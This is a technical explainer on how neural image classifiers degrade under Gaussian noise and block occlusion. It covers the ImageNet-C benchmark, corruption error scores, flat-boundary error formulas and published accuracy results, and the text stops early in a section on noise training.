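# How image classifiers degrade under Gaussian noise and block occlusion, and how this is benchmarked

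## What the two tests do to an image and what accuracy curves to expect

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "airplane". Modern classifiers are neural networks. A training procedure adjusts a network's millions of numerical weights until it correctly labels a large set of example pictures. These networks lose accuracy when random noise covers a picture or when something hides part of it. Researchers measure this loss by damaging test pictures to a known degree and counting how many the network still labels correctly.

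Much of this work uses three public datasets of labelled images. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes, CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes, and MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9.

A network's training pictures are a sample from a larger population, called its training distribution. Clean accuracy is the share of new, undamaged pictures from that population that the network labels correctly. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) reports an error rate of 23.9% on ImageNet for ResNet-50, a widely used network, so its clean accuracy is 76.1%. Chance accuracy is the accuracy expected from random guessing, which is 0.1% with 1,000 equally common classes and 10% with ten. An accuracy curve plots accuracy against the strength of the damage. It starts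 at clean accuracy and should end near chance if the damage is severe enough.

ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values, adds up the products and passes the sum to the next layer. Early layers respond to small neighbourhoods, and deeper layers combine these into larger regions. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and in each layer uses an operation called attention to share information among all the patches. In the first layer of a convolutional network, a hole in the picture changes only the outputs computed where a filter overlaps it, whereas in the first layer of a transformer, attention can spread the hole's effect to every patch.

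### Adding Gaussian noise

To a classifier, a colour picture is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has n = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 of them. With every colour value scaled to run from 0 to 1, the noise test is

x′ = clip(x + e, 0, 1), with each eⱼ drawn independently from N(0, σ²).

Here x is the clean image and e is the noise, with one random number for each colour value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Clipping sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that such noise can appear in low light.

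The mildest Gaussian noise in the benchmark ImageNet-C has σ = 0.08 and the strongest has σ = 0.38. On the scale of 0 to 255 that image files usually use for colour values, these are about 20 and 97 grey levels. A typical colour value shifts by a small but visible amount at the mildest level and by more than a third of the full range at the strongest.

The total change to an image can be measured as a distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between the clean and noisy colour values. Each value adds σ² to the squared distance on average, so the noise moves an image with n values by about σ√n. For n = 150,528, √n is about 388, so the distance before clipping is about 31 at σ = 0.08 and 147 at σ = 0.38. Because the noise is drawn independently for so many values, the fluctuations nearly cancel, and almost every noisy copy is close to this distance from the clean image. For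 comparison, an all-black image and an all-white one are 388 apart.

Clipping has little effect at σ = 0.08 except in very dark or very bright areas, but its effect is considerable at σ = 0.38. A black pixel cannot get darker, so half of the noise draws leave it unchanged, and its average brightness rises by σ/√(2π), about 0.15 or 39 grey levels. White pixels darken by the same amount on average. Strong noise therefore also reduces contrast, even though its mean is zero before clipping, and the formula for the total distance overstates the actual change.

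Values of σ can be compared between papers only when they are on the same pixel scale. PyTorch's *GaussianNoise* expects pixel values from 0 to 1 and has a default σ of 0.1. The image library scikit-image takes the variance, σ², and its default of 0.01 gives the same noise. *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (2016) used standard deviations from 10 to 100, which only make sense on the 0–255 scale and correspond to roughly 0.04 to 0.39 on the 0–1 scale. *On Classification of Distorted Images with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) used 0 to 4 on the 0–255 scale, so its strongest noise, about 0.016 on the 0–1 scale, is a fifth of ImageNet-C's mildest.

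Mistaking a variance for a standard deviation is a more serious error. In *Strategies for Robust Image Classification*, Cavey, Dolan and Stock (2020) tested noise with a variance of 0.05 and at one point wrote "variance σ". The standard deviation is √0.05 ≈ 0.22, or 57 grey levels, but a reader who took 0.05 for σ would calculate 13. With noise of variance 0.05, the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 network fell from 87% to about 63%, and that of their MNIST network fell from 97% to about 18%, not far above chance.

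Finally, the effect of a given σ depends on whether the noise is added before or after normalisation. Most networks receive pictures only after this step, which subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation. In *ConwayNet*, Cohen and Gilmore (2026) divide MNIST values by 0.5 when normalising, so noise with σ = 0.1 added afterwards would amount to only 0.05 on the 0–1 scale. They instead scale the picture to 0–1, corrupt it, clip it, round it to 8 bits and then normalise. The copy of the ImageNet-C code in YAMLE, a machine-learning library, likewise divides by 255, adds the noise, clips, and multiplies back by 255.

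### Covering part of the picture

Block occlusion has an equally short formula:

x′ = (1 − m)x + mv.

The mask m equals 1 at pixels under the block and 0 elsewhere, and v is the fill. Occlusion erases the pixels under the block and leaves the rest unchanged, whereas noise disturbs every pixel but leaves some information in each. Goyal and Dutta (2026), in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, use the same mask formula, locate a block by its top-left corner, and separate uniform fills (one colour throughout) from non-uniform ones.

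The formula doesn't specify how large the block is, where it goes, what fills it, whether there is one block or many, or whether "50% occluded" refers to the picture or to the object in it. A protocol has to settle each of these, because each can affect the results. For example, Goyal and Dutta study the fill colour in binarised networks, whose internal units output only −1 or +1. They prove that, with the block's position fixed, the network's output stays constant over ranges of the fill colour and can jump at a finite number of breakpoints between them. A grey square and a black square in the same place can therefore produce different labels.

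The size of an occluding block can be given as its side length or as the share of the image it hides, and the two are easy to confuse. A square 112 pixels wide spans half the width of a 224 × 224 image but hides 112²/224² = 25% of its area. The same results will therefore give differently shaped curves when plotted against side length and against hidden area. Neither measure shows how much of the object is hidden. If the object fits within the central 112 × 112 pixels, a centred block of that size hides all of it while covering a quarter of the image.

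### Average case and worst case

Gaussian noise and block occlusion are both corruptions, meaning that the experimenter chooses the change without reference to the classifier and assumes that the correct label stays the same. This assumption is harmless for moderate noise. It becomes less reliable for occlusion as the block grows. Once the block hides the whole object, the image keeps its original label only by convention, and a person or a classifier would have to guess it from the background.

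Adversarial perturbations are the other family of image changes, and here someone searches for the small change that fools a particular network. Hendrycks and Dietterich put the contrast in two formulas. For a classifier f, pictures x with labels y, and corruptions c drawn from a set C, corruption robustness is an average,

E over c in C of P(f(c(x)) = y),

while adversarial robustness is a minimum over all added changes δ smaller than some budget b,

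min over ‖δ‖ < b of P(f(x + δ) = y).

*Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) gives an example of why a worst-case test is not enough. Suppose a network correctly labels 99% of the points in the neighbourhood of image A, but only 1% of those around image B. Both neighbourhoods contain an error, so both images fail the worst-case test, even though random noise would almost never cause the network to mislabel A and would nearly always cause it to mislabel B.

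Occlusion can be used in both average-case and worst-case tests. A 56 × 56 pixel square fits into a 224 × 224 image in 169 × 169 = 28,561 positions. An average-case test samples some of these positions and measures the share of images classified correctly. Goyal and Dutta use the worst-case definition, under which a network is robust only if no position and no permitted fill changes the label it assigns.

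### Why accuracy should fall smoothly with noise

A classifier divides the space of possible pictures into regions, one for each label, separated by surfaces called decision boundaries. If a correctly labelled picture is at distance d from the nearest boundary, and that boundary is flat, the smallest adversarial change has size d and moves the picture straight towards the boundary.

Random noise heads nowhere in particular, and only its component along that shortest path matters. Let u be the direction of the path, scaled to length one. The component is u·e = Σ uⱼeⱼ, a weighted sum of independent normal draws. It is therefore itself normal, with mean zero and variance σ²Σuⱼ² = σ². The noisy picture crosses the boundary when this single number exceeds d, which happens with probability

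P(error) = Φ(−d/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The number of pixels has dropped out. Han and colleagues add that, in high dimensions, the result holds for many other kinds of noise too, as long as the draws are independent and none dominates, because a sum of many small independent terms is close to normal anyway.

For an image at distance d = 0.25 from the decision boundary, noise of σ = 0.08 has a probability of Φ(−3.1), about 0.1%, of pushing it across. At σ = 0.38 the probability is Φ(−0.66), about 26%. The noisy copies lie about 31 and 147 units from the original, more than 100 times as far as the boundary, but most stay on the correct side because the noise is spread over 150,528 directions and only one of them leads across the boundary.

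A test set contains pictures at many distances, and the accuracy curve averages over them. The table shows this calculation for an invented set with equal numbers of pictures at four distances.

| Distance to boundary | Error at σ = 0.08 | Error at σ = 0.20 | Error at σ = 0.38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10.6% | 30.9% | 39.6% |
| 0.25 | 0.1% | 10.6% | 25.5% |
| 0.50 | below 0.01% | 0.6% | 9.4% |
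| 1.00 | below 0.01% | below 0.01% | 0.4% |
| Average accuracy | 97.3% | 89.5% | 81.3% |

The images nearest the decision boundary account for nearly all the errors at low σ, and more distant images are misclassified as σ grows. Accuracy therefore falls gradually, without a sudden drop at any particular σ. Two networks with the same clean accuracy can have quite different curves, because clean accuracy depends only on which side of the boundary each image lies, while the curve also depends on how far the image is from it.

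In CIFAR-10, Han and colleagues found that the images most vulnerable to noise tend to have neutral colours and an object that resembles its background, while the least vulnerable are bright with strong contrast. Their network's predictions were also far more stable under noise for frogs than for airplanes.

### How well the flat-boundary formula fits real networks

The boundaries of a neural network are not flat, so the formula needs testing. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that if boundaries curve only slightly, random noise must be about √n times as long as the smallest adversarial change before it flips a label. For ImageNet networks that factor is about 400. They also tested an intermediate case on four networks by searching for the smallest change that flips the label within a randomly chosen subspace of m dimensions. The theory predicts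 a factor of √(n/m) here, and the measured distances exceeded the prediction by at most 10% on average, even in subspaces with a hundredth of the full dimension. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, extended the theory to Gaussian noise of any covariance and to boundaries that are only approximately flat near the image.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested the relation for Gaussian noise itself by running it backwards. If a share p of noisy copies goes wrong at noise level σ, a flat boundary must lie at distance

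d = −σΦ⁻¹(p).

For each test picture, Ford and colleagues found the σ at which the network mislabelled 1% of noisy copies, which puts the predicted boundary at a distance of 2.33σ. They then looked for the nearest actual error with projected gradient descent, which alters the picture step by step in whatever direction most increases the network's error. They tested networks with ordinary training and networks trained on noisy pictures, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Most pictures fell close to the predicted line. The search can only overestimate the true distance, because it may miss a closer error. It was also cut off at a distance of 1, so the test is informative mainly for pictures near a boundary.

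One of their ImageNet examples is a photograph of a panda. At σ = 0.08, the network classified 0.1% of noisy copies as a miniature poodle. From that rate, the formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246 from the original, and the search found one at 0.189. The noisy copies were much farther away, at about 31.4. A close match for one wrong label doesn't guarantee a match for the others. When the search accepted any wrong label, it found an "indri", a kind of lemur, at distance 0.024. If that boundary were flat too, about 38% of noisy copies would cross it.

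Part of the relation holds for a boundary of any shape. Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which limits how far points drawn from a normal distribution can typically lie from a set of given probability. It implies that when a share p below one half of noisy copies is misclassified, the median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(p). A flat boundary attains this maximum. Because the theorem concerns distances from the noisy copies, it does not justify the prediction for the clean image when the boundary is curved.

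The largest deviation from the formula in the main experiment came from a CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training, meaning training on pictures that an attack had altered to fool it. Its nearest errors were further from the clean pictures than the formula predicts from its error rate in noise. An MNIST network trained the same way did not follow the formula at all. It had apparently learned to threshold its input, turning each grey value nearly black or nearly white, which cancels small changes but makes its boundaries far from flat. It withstood small adversarial changes, but in Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3 its accuracy was 78.2%, against 96.9% for an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues also drew two-dimensional slices through image space, and in some of them the boundary does not look flat. In one slice, which passes through a clean picture and two random errors, the boundary never comes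 near the clean picture.

Han and colleagues compared flat-boundary estimates with direct sampling on a CIFAR-10 network and found that the estimates worsened as σ grew, because stronger noise reaches parts of the space where the boundary has had room to bend. An estimate based on a single flat boundary also cannot give an error above 50%, however large σ becomes, whereas the accuracy of real networks with many classes can fall almost to chance.

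A better estimate accounts for all the boundaries around an image. If they are perpendicular to one another, the probability that a noisy copy keeps the correct label is the product of its probabilities of staying on the right side of each boundary. At d = 0.25 and σ = 0.38, one boundary leaves 74% of noisy copies with the correct label, while ten perpendicular boundaries at that distance would leave only about 5%. Han and colleagues found that the boundaries of real networks are far from perpendicular, so they replace the product with a joint normal probability that takes the angles into account. At the high noise levels of a benchmark, the one-boundary formula therefore explains why the accuracy curve slopes but poorly predicts how low it goes.

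### Why placement shapes the occlusion curve

Occlusion has no counterpart to Φ(−d/σ), because its effect depends on what the block hides. Geometry alone still determines much of the accuracy curve. For example, if a classifier fails exactly when the block covers the centre of the image, its accuracy curve depends only on the rule for placing the block.

Let a square of side s land at random, wholly inside a picture of width W. Its left edge can lie anywhere from 0 to W − s. As long as s is below W/2, the square spans the vertical midline for a stretch of positions of length s, so the probability is s/(W − s). The same holds for the horizontal midline, independently, and the square covers the centre with probability

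(s/(W − s))² for s < W/2, and 1 from s = W/2 on.

Some protocols might instead place the center of the square anywhere in the image and clip any part that extends past the edge. The probability is then (s/W)². For W = 224, the two rules compare as follows.

| Side of square | Nominal share of picture | Covers centre, square wholly inside | Covers centre, overhang allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
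| 56 | 6.3% | 11.1% | 6.3% |
| 84 | 14.1% | 36.0% | 14.1% |
| 112 | 25.0% | 100% | 25.0% |

Under the first rule, a 56-pixel square takes up 6% of the image and covers the centre 11% of the time. A 112-pixel square always covers the centre, although it leaves three quarters of the image visible, so the imaginary classifier would score zero. Under the second rule, the classifier would score 75% at that size. If the square were fixed in the middle, it would score zero at every size.

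The effect is weaker but still present for real objects, which are larger than a point. Suppose an object fills the central 112 by 112 pixels of a 224 by 224 picture, and a square of the same size as the object is placed at random inside the picture. The square always covers 25% of the picture, but it covers between 25% and 100% of the object, with an average of 56%.

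## ImageNet-C and its five levels of Gaussian noise

In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich published ImageNet-C, which fixed a five-level scale of Gaussian noise from σ = 0.08 to σ = 0.38. Earlier studies had chosen their own noise levels, so a better result could come from a better network or from weaker noise. A common set of damaged images would remove that doubt and make it harder to select only the flattering results.

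### Building the benchmark

ImageNet-C consists of algorithmically corrupted copies of ImageNet's validation set, 50,000 photographs used for testing. It covers 15 types of corruption. The three noise types are Gaussian noise, shot noise (which imitates the random arrival of light at a sensor) and impulse noise (which turns scattered pixels to extreme values). The four blurs are defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom. The weather group contains snow, frost, fog and brightness, and the digital group contains contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression. Each type has five severity levels, which gives 75 corrupted copies of the validation set, or 3.75 million images.

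Hendrycks and Dietterich cropped the photographs to 224 by 224 pixels and released the corrupted images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so the images with Gaussian noise also have slight compression artifacts.

ImageNet-C is meant to test networks on corruptions they have not met before. "Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" therefore discourages training on the 15 types and asks anyone who does so to say so. The benchmark includes four extra types for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation. Training on other distortions is allowed, such as uniform noise, in which every value within a fixed range is equally likely.

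Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, measured how much noise it takes to make a standard ResNet-50 mislabel a picture. The median distance was 39.0 for Gaussian noise and 39.1 for uniform noise. If the network responds almost identically to both, allowing training on uniform noise comes close to allowing training on the Gaussian noise used in the test.

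### Noise levels and image size

ImageNet-C has smaller companions. Tiny ImageNet-C uses pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, and CIFAR-10-C uses the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10. The adapted benchmark code in YAMLE chooses σ according to the size of the image:

| Severity | ImageNet-C (224 pixels wide) | Tiny ImageNet-C (64 pixels) | CIFAR-10-C (32 pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
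| 2 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

"Severity 5" means a different amount of noise on each of the three benchmarks. On CIFAR-10-C it is σ = 0.10, between the first and second levels of ImageNet-C. On Tiny ImageNet-C it is σ = 0.18, the third level of ImageNet-C. The levels are also spaced differently, since each step on ImageNet-C multiplies σ by about 1.5, while the last two steps on CIFAR-10-C add only 0.01 each.

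Lower noise levels make sense for small images, because the same σ destroys more of their content. If a noisy photograph 224 pixels wide is shrunk to 32 pixels by averaging each 7 × 7 block into one pixel, each new pixel averages 49 independent noise values, which divides the noise's standard deviation by √49 = 7. Ignoring clipping, noise of σ = 0.38 in the large image becomes about 0.054 in the small one, which is milder than severity 2 of CIFAR-10-C.

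A network that receives the large picture can do something similar, since its filters add up neighbouring pixels. This can recover coarse shapes but not fine texture, because averaging removes the texture along with the noise. Losing texture matters for ImageNet, where many classes are dog breeds that differ in small details. A CIFAR-10 picture has few spare pixels to average.

The flat-boundary formula Φ(−d/σ) leads to the same conclusion, because the distance d to the boundary tends to grow with the number of pixels. If every pixel of a 32-pixel-wide picture becomes a 7 × 7 block of identical pixels, all distances between pictures grow sevenfold. A network that averaged each block would tolerate noise with seven times the σ.

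*Benchmark Generation Framework with Customizable Distortions for Image Classifier Robustness* (2023) reports that the measured distance between original and noisy pictures at severity 5 of ImageNet-C averages 99.3, well below the 147 given by σ√n. Clipping explains much of the gap, and JPEG compression probably explains part of the rest, since it smooths away some fine detail.

### From 75 error rates to one score

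Let E(f, s, c) be the error rate of network f on corruption c at severity s. The corruption error (CE) compares it with the error rate of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012:

CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, s, c) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, s, c),

where both sums run over the five severities. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors. Papers write both as percentages, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. The division puts easy and hard corruptions on a similar footing. AlexNet's average error is 88.6% under Gaussian noise but only 56.5% under changed brightness.

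A network can have a low mCE simply because it makes few errors on clean pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore defined a second score that counts only the errors that the corruption adds:

Relative CE(f, c) = Σₛ [E(f, s, c) − E(f, clean)] / Σₛ [E(AlexNet, s, c) − E(AlexNet, clean)].

Relative mCE, like mCE, is an average over 15 corruptions. The following example uses invented error rates for a single corruption and replaces AlexNet with an invented baseline.

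| | Clean error | Errors at severities 1 to 5 | Sum | CE | Relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40% | 60, 70, 80, 92, 98 | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| Network X | 20% | 30, 40, 50, 65, 85 | 270 | 67.5 | 85 |
| Network Y | 30% | 38, 46, 56, 70, 90 | 300 | 75 | 75 |

For network X, CE is 270/400 = 67.5%. Its relative CE is (270 − 5 × 20)/(400 − 5 × 40) = 170/200 = 85%. Network X makes fewer errors than Y at every severity, but Y has the better relative score because its error on clean images was already higher, which left less room for it to rise.

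### The results of 2019

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested the well-known architectures of the time, all trained on clean ImageNet pictures:

| Network | Clean error | Gaussian CE | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 89 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 87 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 80 | 76.7 | 105.0 |

The networks had improved steadily on mCE, but ResNet-50 was slightly worse than AlexNet on relative mCE. The two researchers concluded that corruption robustness in itself had barely changed between these two networks. Better clean accuracy explained most of the improvement in mCE.

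The strength of that conclusion depends on measuring degradation as a difference rather than a ratio. The *Appendix to Increasing the robustness of DNNs against image corruptions*, which accompanies another version of the work by Rusak and colleagues, lists average accuracy over the five levels of Gaussian noise as 11.4% for AlexNet and 29.3% for ResNet-50. AlexNet fell from 56.5% and lost 45 percentage points, while ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% and lost 47, so their relative scores are nearly equal. But AlexNet could have lost at most 11 more points. A ratio would show clear progress, since AlexNet kept only a fifth of its clean accuracy and ResNet-50 kept almost two fifths.

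Some newer designs in the same study did better than AlexNet even by the relative measure. ResNeXt-101, a larger network related to ResNet-50, had an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1.

### An actual accuracy curve

An mCE doesn't show how accuracy falls from one severity to the next. For the standard ResNet-50, separate measurements show how accuracy falls as Gaussian noise increases. Its accuracy on clean images is 76.1%. For each test image, Rusak and colleagues strengthened a random noise pattern until the network made a mistake. The median distance was 39.0, which corresponds to σ ≈ 39.0/388 ≈ 0.10, so accuracy should be near 50% at that level. At severity 3, where σ = 0.18, *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) reports 27.6% accuracy.

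Accuracy averages 29.3% across the five levels, so the five accuracies add up to 146.5 points. Severity 3 accounts for 27.6 points, and severities 1 and 2, which lie on either side of σ = 0.10, should account for roughly 100 together. That leaves about 19 points for severities 4 and 5 combined. This estimate is rough, particularly because the search by Rusak and colleagues did not use the compressed files, but it indicates that a standard ResNet-50 mislabels the great majority of pictures at the two strongest levels.

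*SITA* (2021), a paper on adapting networks to individual test images, reports accuracy at every severity. Its ImageNet network is more robust than the standard ResNet-50, with 41.3% accuracy at severity 3 and 38.6% on average, so its results are a better guide to how accuracy falls as noise increases than to the standard network's exact accuracy at each level.

| Severity | σ, ImageNet-C | Accuracy, ImageNet-C | σ, CIFAR-10-C | Accuracy, CIFAR-10-C |
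|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 65.0% | 0.04 | 87.4% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 56.4% | 0.06 | 74.0% |
| 3 | 0.18 | 41.3% | 0.08 | 55.6% |
| 4 | 0.26 | 23.0% | 0.09 | 45.5% |
| 5 | 0.38 | 7.3% | 0.10 | 37.4% |

Both curves fall gradually, as expected from the flat-boundary argument. At severity 5 the ImageNet network has lost most of its accuracy, but the remaining 7.3% is still 73 times the chance level for 1,000 classes.

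At σ = 0.08, the ImageNet network still classifies 65.0% of images correctly across 1,000 classes, while the CIFAR-10 network classifies 55.6% correctly across only ten. This is consistent with the argument that a given σ does more damage to small images, although the two networks differ in more than input size.

The severity numbering also distorts the shape of the CIFAR-10 curve. Plotted against severity, accuracy seems to level off at the end, dropping by 18.4 points from severity 2 to 3, then by 10.1 and 8.1. This is almost entirely because σ rises by 0.02 in the first of these steps and by only 0.01 in each of the other two. Per 0.01 of σ, the drops are 9.2, 10.1 and 8.1 points. For the ImageNet network, the corresponding drops are between 1.3 and 2.5 points per 0.01.

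### What the average leaves out

Because CE adds errors over severities, it doesn't show how error changes with severity. Network X in the invented example had errors of 30, 40, 50, 65 and 85%. A network with errors of 50, 52, 54, 56 and 58% has the same sum and therefore the same CE, although it fails on half of the mildest pictures, compared with 30% for network X. Network X would be much better for a camera that usually produces slight noise, but worse for one that works in near darkness.

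Some researchers report only severity 5 instead of the average over the five severities, a common practice in work on test-time adaptation. "Accuracy on ImageNet-C" could therefore refer to either number, and the two can differ widely. Over all 15 corruptions, the ImageNet network in *SITA* has an average accuracy of 20.5% at severity 5 and 41.7% over the five severities.

Severity levels also aren't comparable in difficulty across corruption types. The same network scores higher on the strongest brightness change (58.2%) than on the second level of Gaussian noise (56.4%). *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) tried to match severities for six new corruptions by measuring how much each changed 500 sample images per dataset. At severity 5, the new corruptions were often still harsher than those from ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C.

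Dividing by AlexNet's errors gives some corruptions more weight than others. One extra percentage point of error on brightness adds 1/0.565 ≈ 1.8 points to that corruption's CE, while one on Gaussian noise adds 1/0.886 ≈ 1.1. These weights depend on how a network from 2012 performed on each corruption, not on how often the corruption occurs or how much harm a mistake would do. Hendrycks and Dietterich accept that the choice of AlexNet is arbitrary and say that any baseline would do, even one that is always wrong, which would make mCE equal to the plain average error.

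*Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) reports an mCE of 76.7 and an average accuracy of 39.2% for ResNet-50. The network therefore mislabels 60.8% of the pictures on average, not the 76.7% a reader would infer by mistaking mCE for an error rate.

The same paper shows how much the score depends on whether a network may adapt to the test pictures. ResNet-50 contains batch-normalisation layers, which rescale its internal signals using a mean and a variance stored from training. Noise shifts those signals, so the stored values no longer fit. Recomputing them from the corrupted test pictures, without labels, lowered mCE from 76.7 to 62.2 and raised accuracy to 50.7%. Partial adaptation with only eight pictures at a time lowered mCE to 65.0.

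Adaptation can have an even larger effect on Gaussian noise alone. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* reports that a method called Tent, which also adjusts some of the network's weights during the test to make its predictions more confident, raised ResNet-50's accuracy at severity 3 from 27.6% to 54.8%. Much of the drop in the original curve therefore comes from a mismatch in internal scaling that a few test pictures can help to correct. Whether that counts as robustness depends on whether the application can supply many pictures with the same noise, as a factory camera with a steady fault can, or only one, as when a phone receives a single noisy photograph.

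Three of the 15 corruptions are types of noise, so training on Gaussian noise can lower mCE, from 77 to 65 in one experiment by Rusak and colleagues.

### Stored files and recomputed noise

Researchers can download the JPEG files or use the public code to add the noise to clean pictures just before the network receives them. Ford and colleagues found that this choice noticeably affects the results, even though people can hardly see the difference between the pictures. They tested two copies of Inception v3, a convolutional network, one with ordinary training and one trained on Gaussian noise with σ up to 0.4. Accuracy below is the average over the five levels of Gaussian noise.

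| Training | Fresh noise | Stored JPEG files |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.3% | 36.6% |
| With Gaussian noise | 67.5% | 40.3% |

The noise-trained network led by 27 points with fresh noise but by less than 4 on the stored files. At severity 5 its accuracy fell from 57% to 10%. JPEG compression is a likely reason. It rounds off fine detail within each block of 8 × 8 pixels, so the noise at one pixel is no longer independent of the noise at its neighbours, and the network had trained only on independent noise.

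Training on noise does not always cause this collapse. According to the *Appendix to Increasing the robustness of DNNs against image corruptions*, another Inception v3 trained with σ = 0.4 reached 60.8% on the stored files. That network had completed ordinary training before noise was introduced, and half of the images in each training batch stayed clean. Either difference might have helped.

Hendrycks and Dietterich advise using the stored ImageNet-C files so that results stay comparable. Freshly generated noise may still be a better test for a camera whose pictures never pass through JPEG compression, but those results don't belong in the same table as results on the stored files. CIFAR-10-C avoids the problem because its files are uncompressed arrays. Cohen and Gilmore, who generate their own noise, checked their procedure against CIFAR-10-C and obtained the same results.

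### No test of block occlusion

None of the 15 corruptions covers part of the picture with a solid block. Snow, frost and fog obscure some of the object, but they spread over the whole picture and also change its colours and contrast.

The ImageNet-C corruption closest to block occlusion is spatter, one of the four extra types, which imitates rain or mud on a lens. In the YAMLE code, severities 1 to 3 add translucent drops of water, and severities 4 and 5 add brown blotches of mud. The code applies the mud with the same formula as block occlusion, using brown as the fill and random, soft-edged shapes as the mask. The severity number does not directly set how much of the picture the mud hides. Spatter also does not count towards mCE, so a good mCE is not direct evidence that a network can handle occlusion.

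### Scores and protocols since 2025

Scores have improved greatly since 2019. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a vision transformer with seven billion weights that learned from pictures without labels. To test it, the researchers kept those weights fixed and trained only a simple linear classifier on top, using clean ImageNet pictures. Their results table from August 2025 includes these models:

| Model | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C score (lower is better) |
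|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 19.6 |
| PEcore | 89.3% | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 24.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 30.0 |

It is unclear from the table whether the score of 19.6 is an mCE or a plain average error. A plain error of 19.6% means an average accuracy of 80.4%. AlexNet's average error over the 15 corruptions is 78.9%, so an mCE of 19.6 would mean an error of about 15.5% and an accuracy of about 84.5%. Both accuracies are more than twice ResNet-50's 39.2%.

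Clean accuracy no longer predicts how models rank on corrupted images. SigLIP 2 is more accurate than DINOv2 on clean images but clearly less accurate on corrupted ones. In 2019, networks with similar clean error had fairly similar corruption errors.

Two things complicate a comparison with the older scores. First, the models in this table take images 448 or 512 pixels wide. If the researchers enlarged the stored 224-pixel files, they spread each pixel's noise over its neighbours, making it smoother than the noise ResNet-50 received. Second, a very large training set may already contain noisy, blurred and compressed images, in which case ImageNet-C no longer tests the model on unfamiliar corruptions.

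Researchers still use the benchmark in 2026, sometimes in modified form. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) keeps the five severities and reports a separate error rate for each. It also describes all its metrics, including mCE, as error percentages, which suggests that it averages the error rates without dividing them by AlexNet's. If so, its mCE is not on the same scale as the 2019 mCE. *SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki et al., 2026) adapts ImageNet-C to test methods that remove an unwanted feature from a network's internal description of a picture.

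Cohen and Gilmore extend the scale to nine severities, the first five of which match the benchmark, because no published set covers the whole range from clean pictures to pure noise. The longer scale shows where accuracy falls to chance, but it also lowers average accuracy, so they report the gain from their method separately for severities 1 to 5 and 1 to 9.

The average over severity levels can depend considerably on where the scale stops. Without severity 5, the ImageNet network in *SITA* would average 46.4% accuracy under Gaussian noise instead of 38.6%. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, severity 5 is deliberately harsh but leaves accuracy above chance. At that level of Gaussian noise, the noise-trained network of Ford and colleagues labelled 57% of ImageNet pictures correctly before compression, so many of the pictures keep usable information.

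Other papers use a single level. *HOLE* (2025) adds noise of σ = 0.1 to CIFAR-10 images, matching severity 5 of CIFAR-10-C. Accuracy fell from 89.5% to 63.0% for a ResNet-50 and from 96.0% to 91.5% for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Testing one level ranks the two networks at that level, but it cannot show whether the transformer degrades more slowly at every noise level or only starts to fail at a higher one.

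Two tests with the same σ are not necessarily equivalent. At σ = 0.10 on CIFAR-10, the ResNet-26 in *SITA* scored 37.4%, far below both networks in *HOLE*. Architecture and training may explain the gap, but image size could also contribute. ViT-B/16 normally takes pictures 224 pixels wide, so researchers have to enlarge CIFAR-10 pictures sevenfold for it. Noise added before the enlargement turns into coarse blotches, while noise added afterwards stays fine-grained and is much easier for the network to average away.

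## Whether training on noise carries over to other noise

Training a network on Gaussian noise usually improves its accuracy on images with Gaussian noise. The gain is more useful if it extends to noise, blur or weather absent from training, because nobody can predict every way a picture might degrade. Two studies from the University of Tübingen, published in 2018 and 2020, seem to disagree about whether it does.

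### People and networks in uniform noise

The first study built on earlier comparisons by Samuel Dodge and Lina Karam. In 2016 they found that networks were particularly vulnerable to blur and Gaussian noise. In 2017 they compared networks with people and, according to Rusak and colleagues, found that the networks lost accuracy much faster as the distortion grew.

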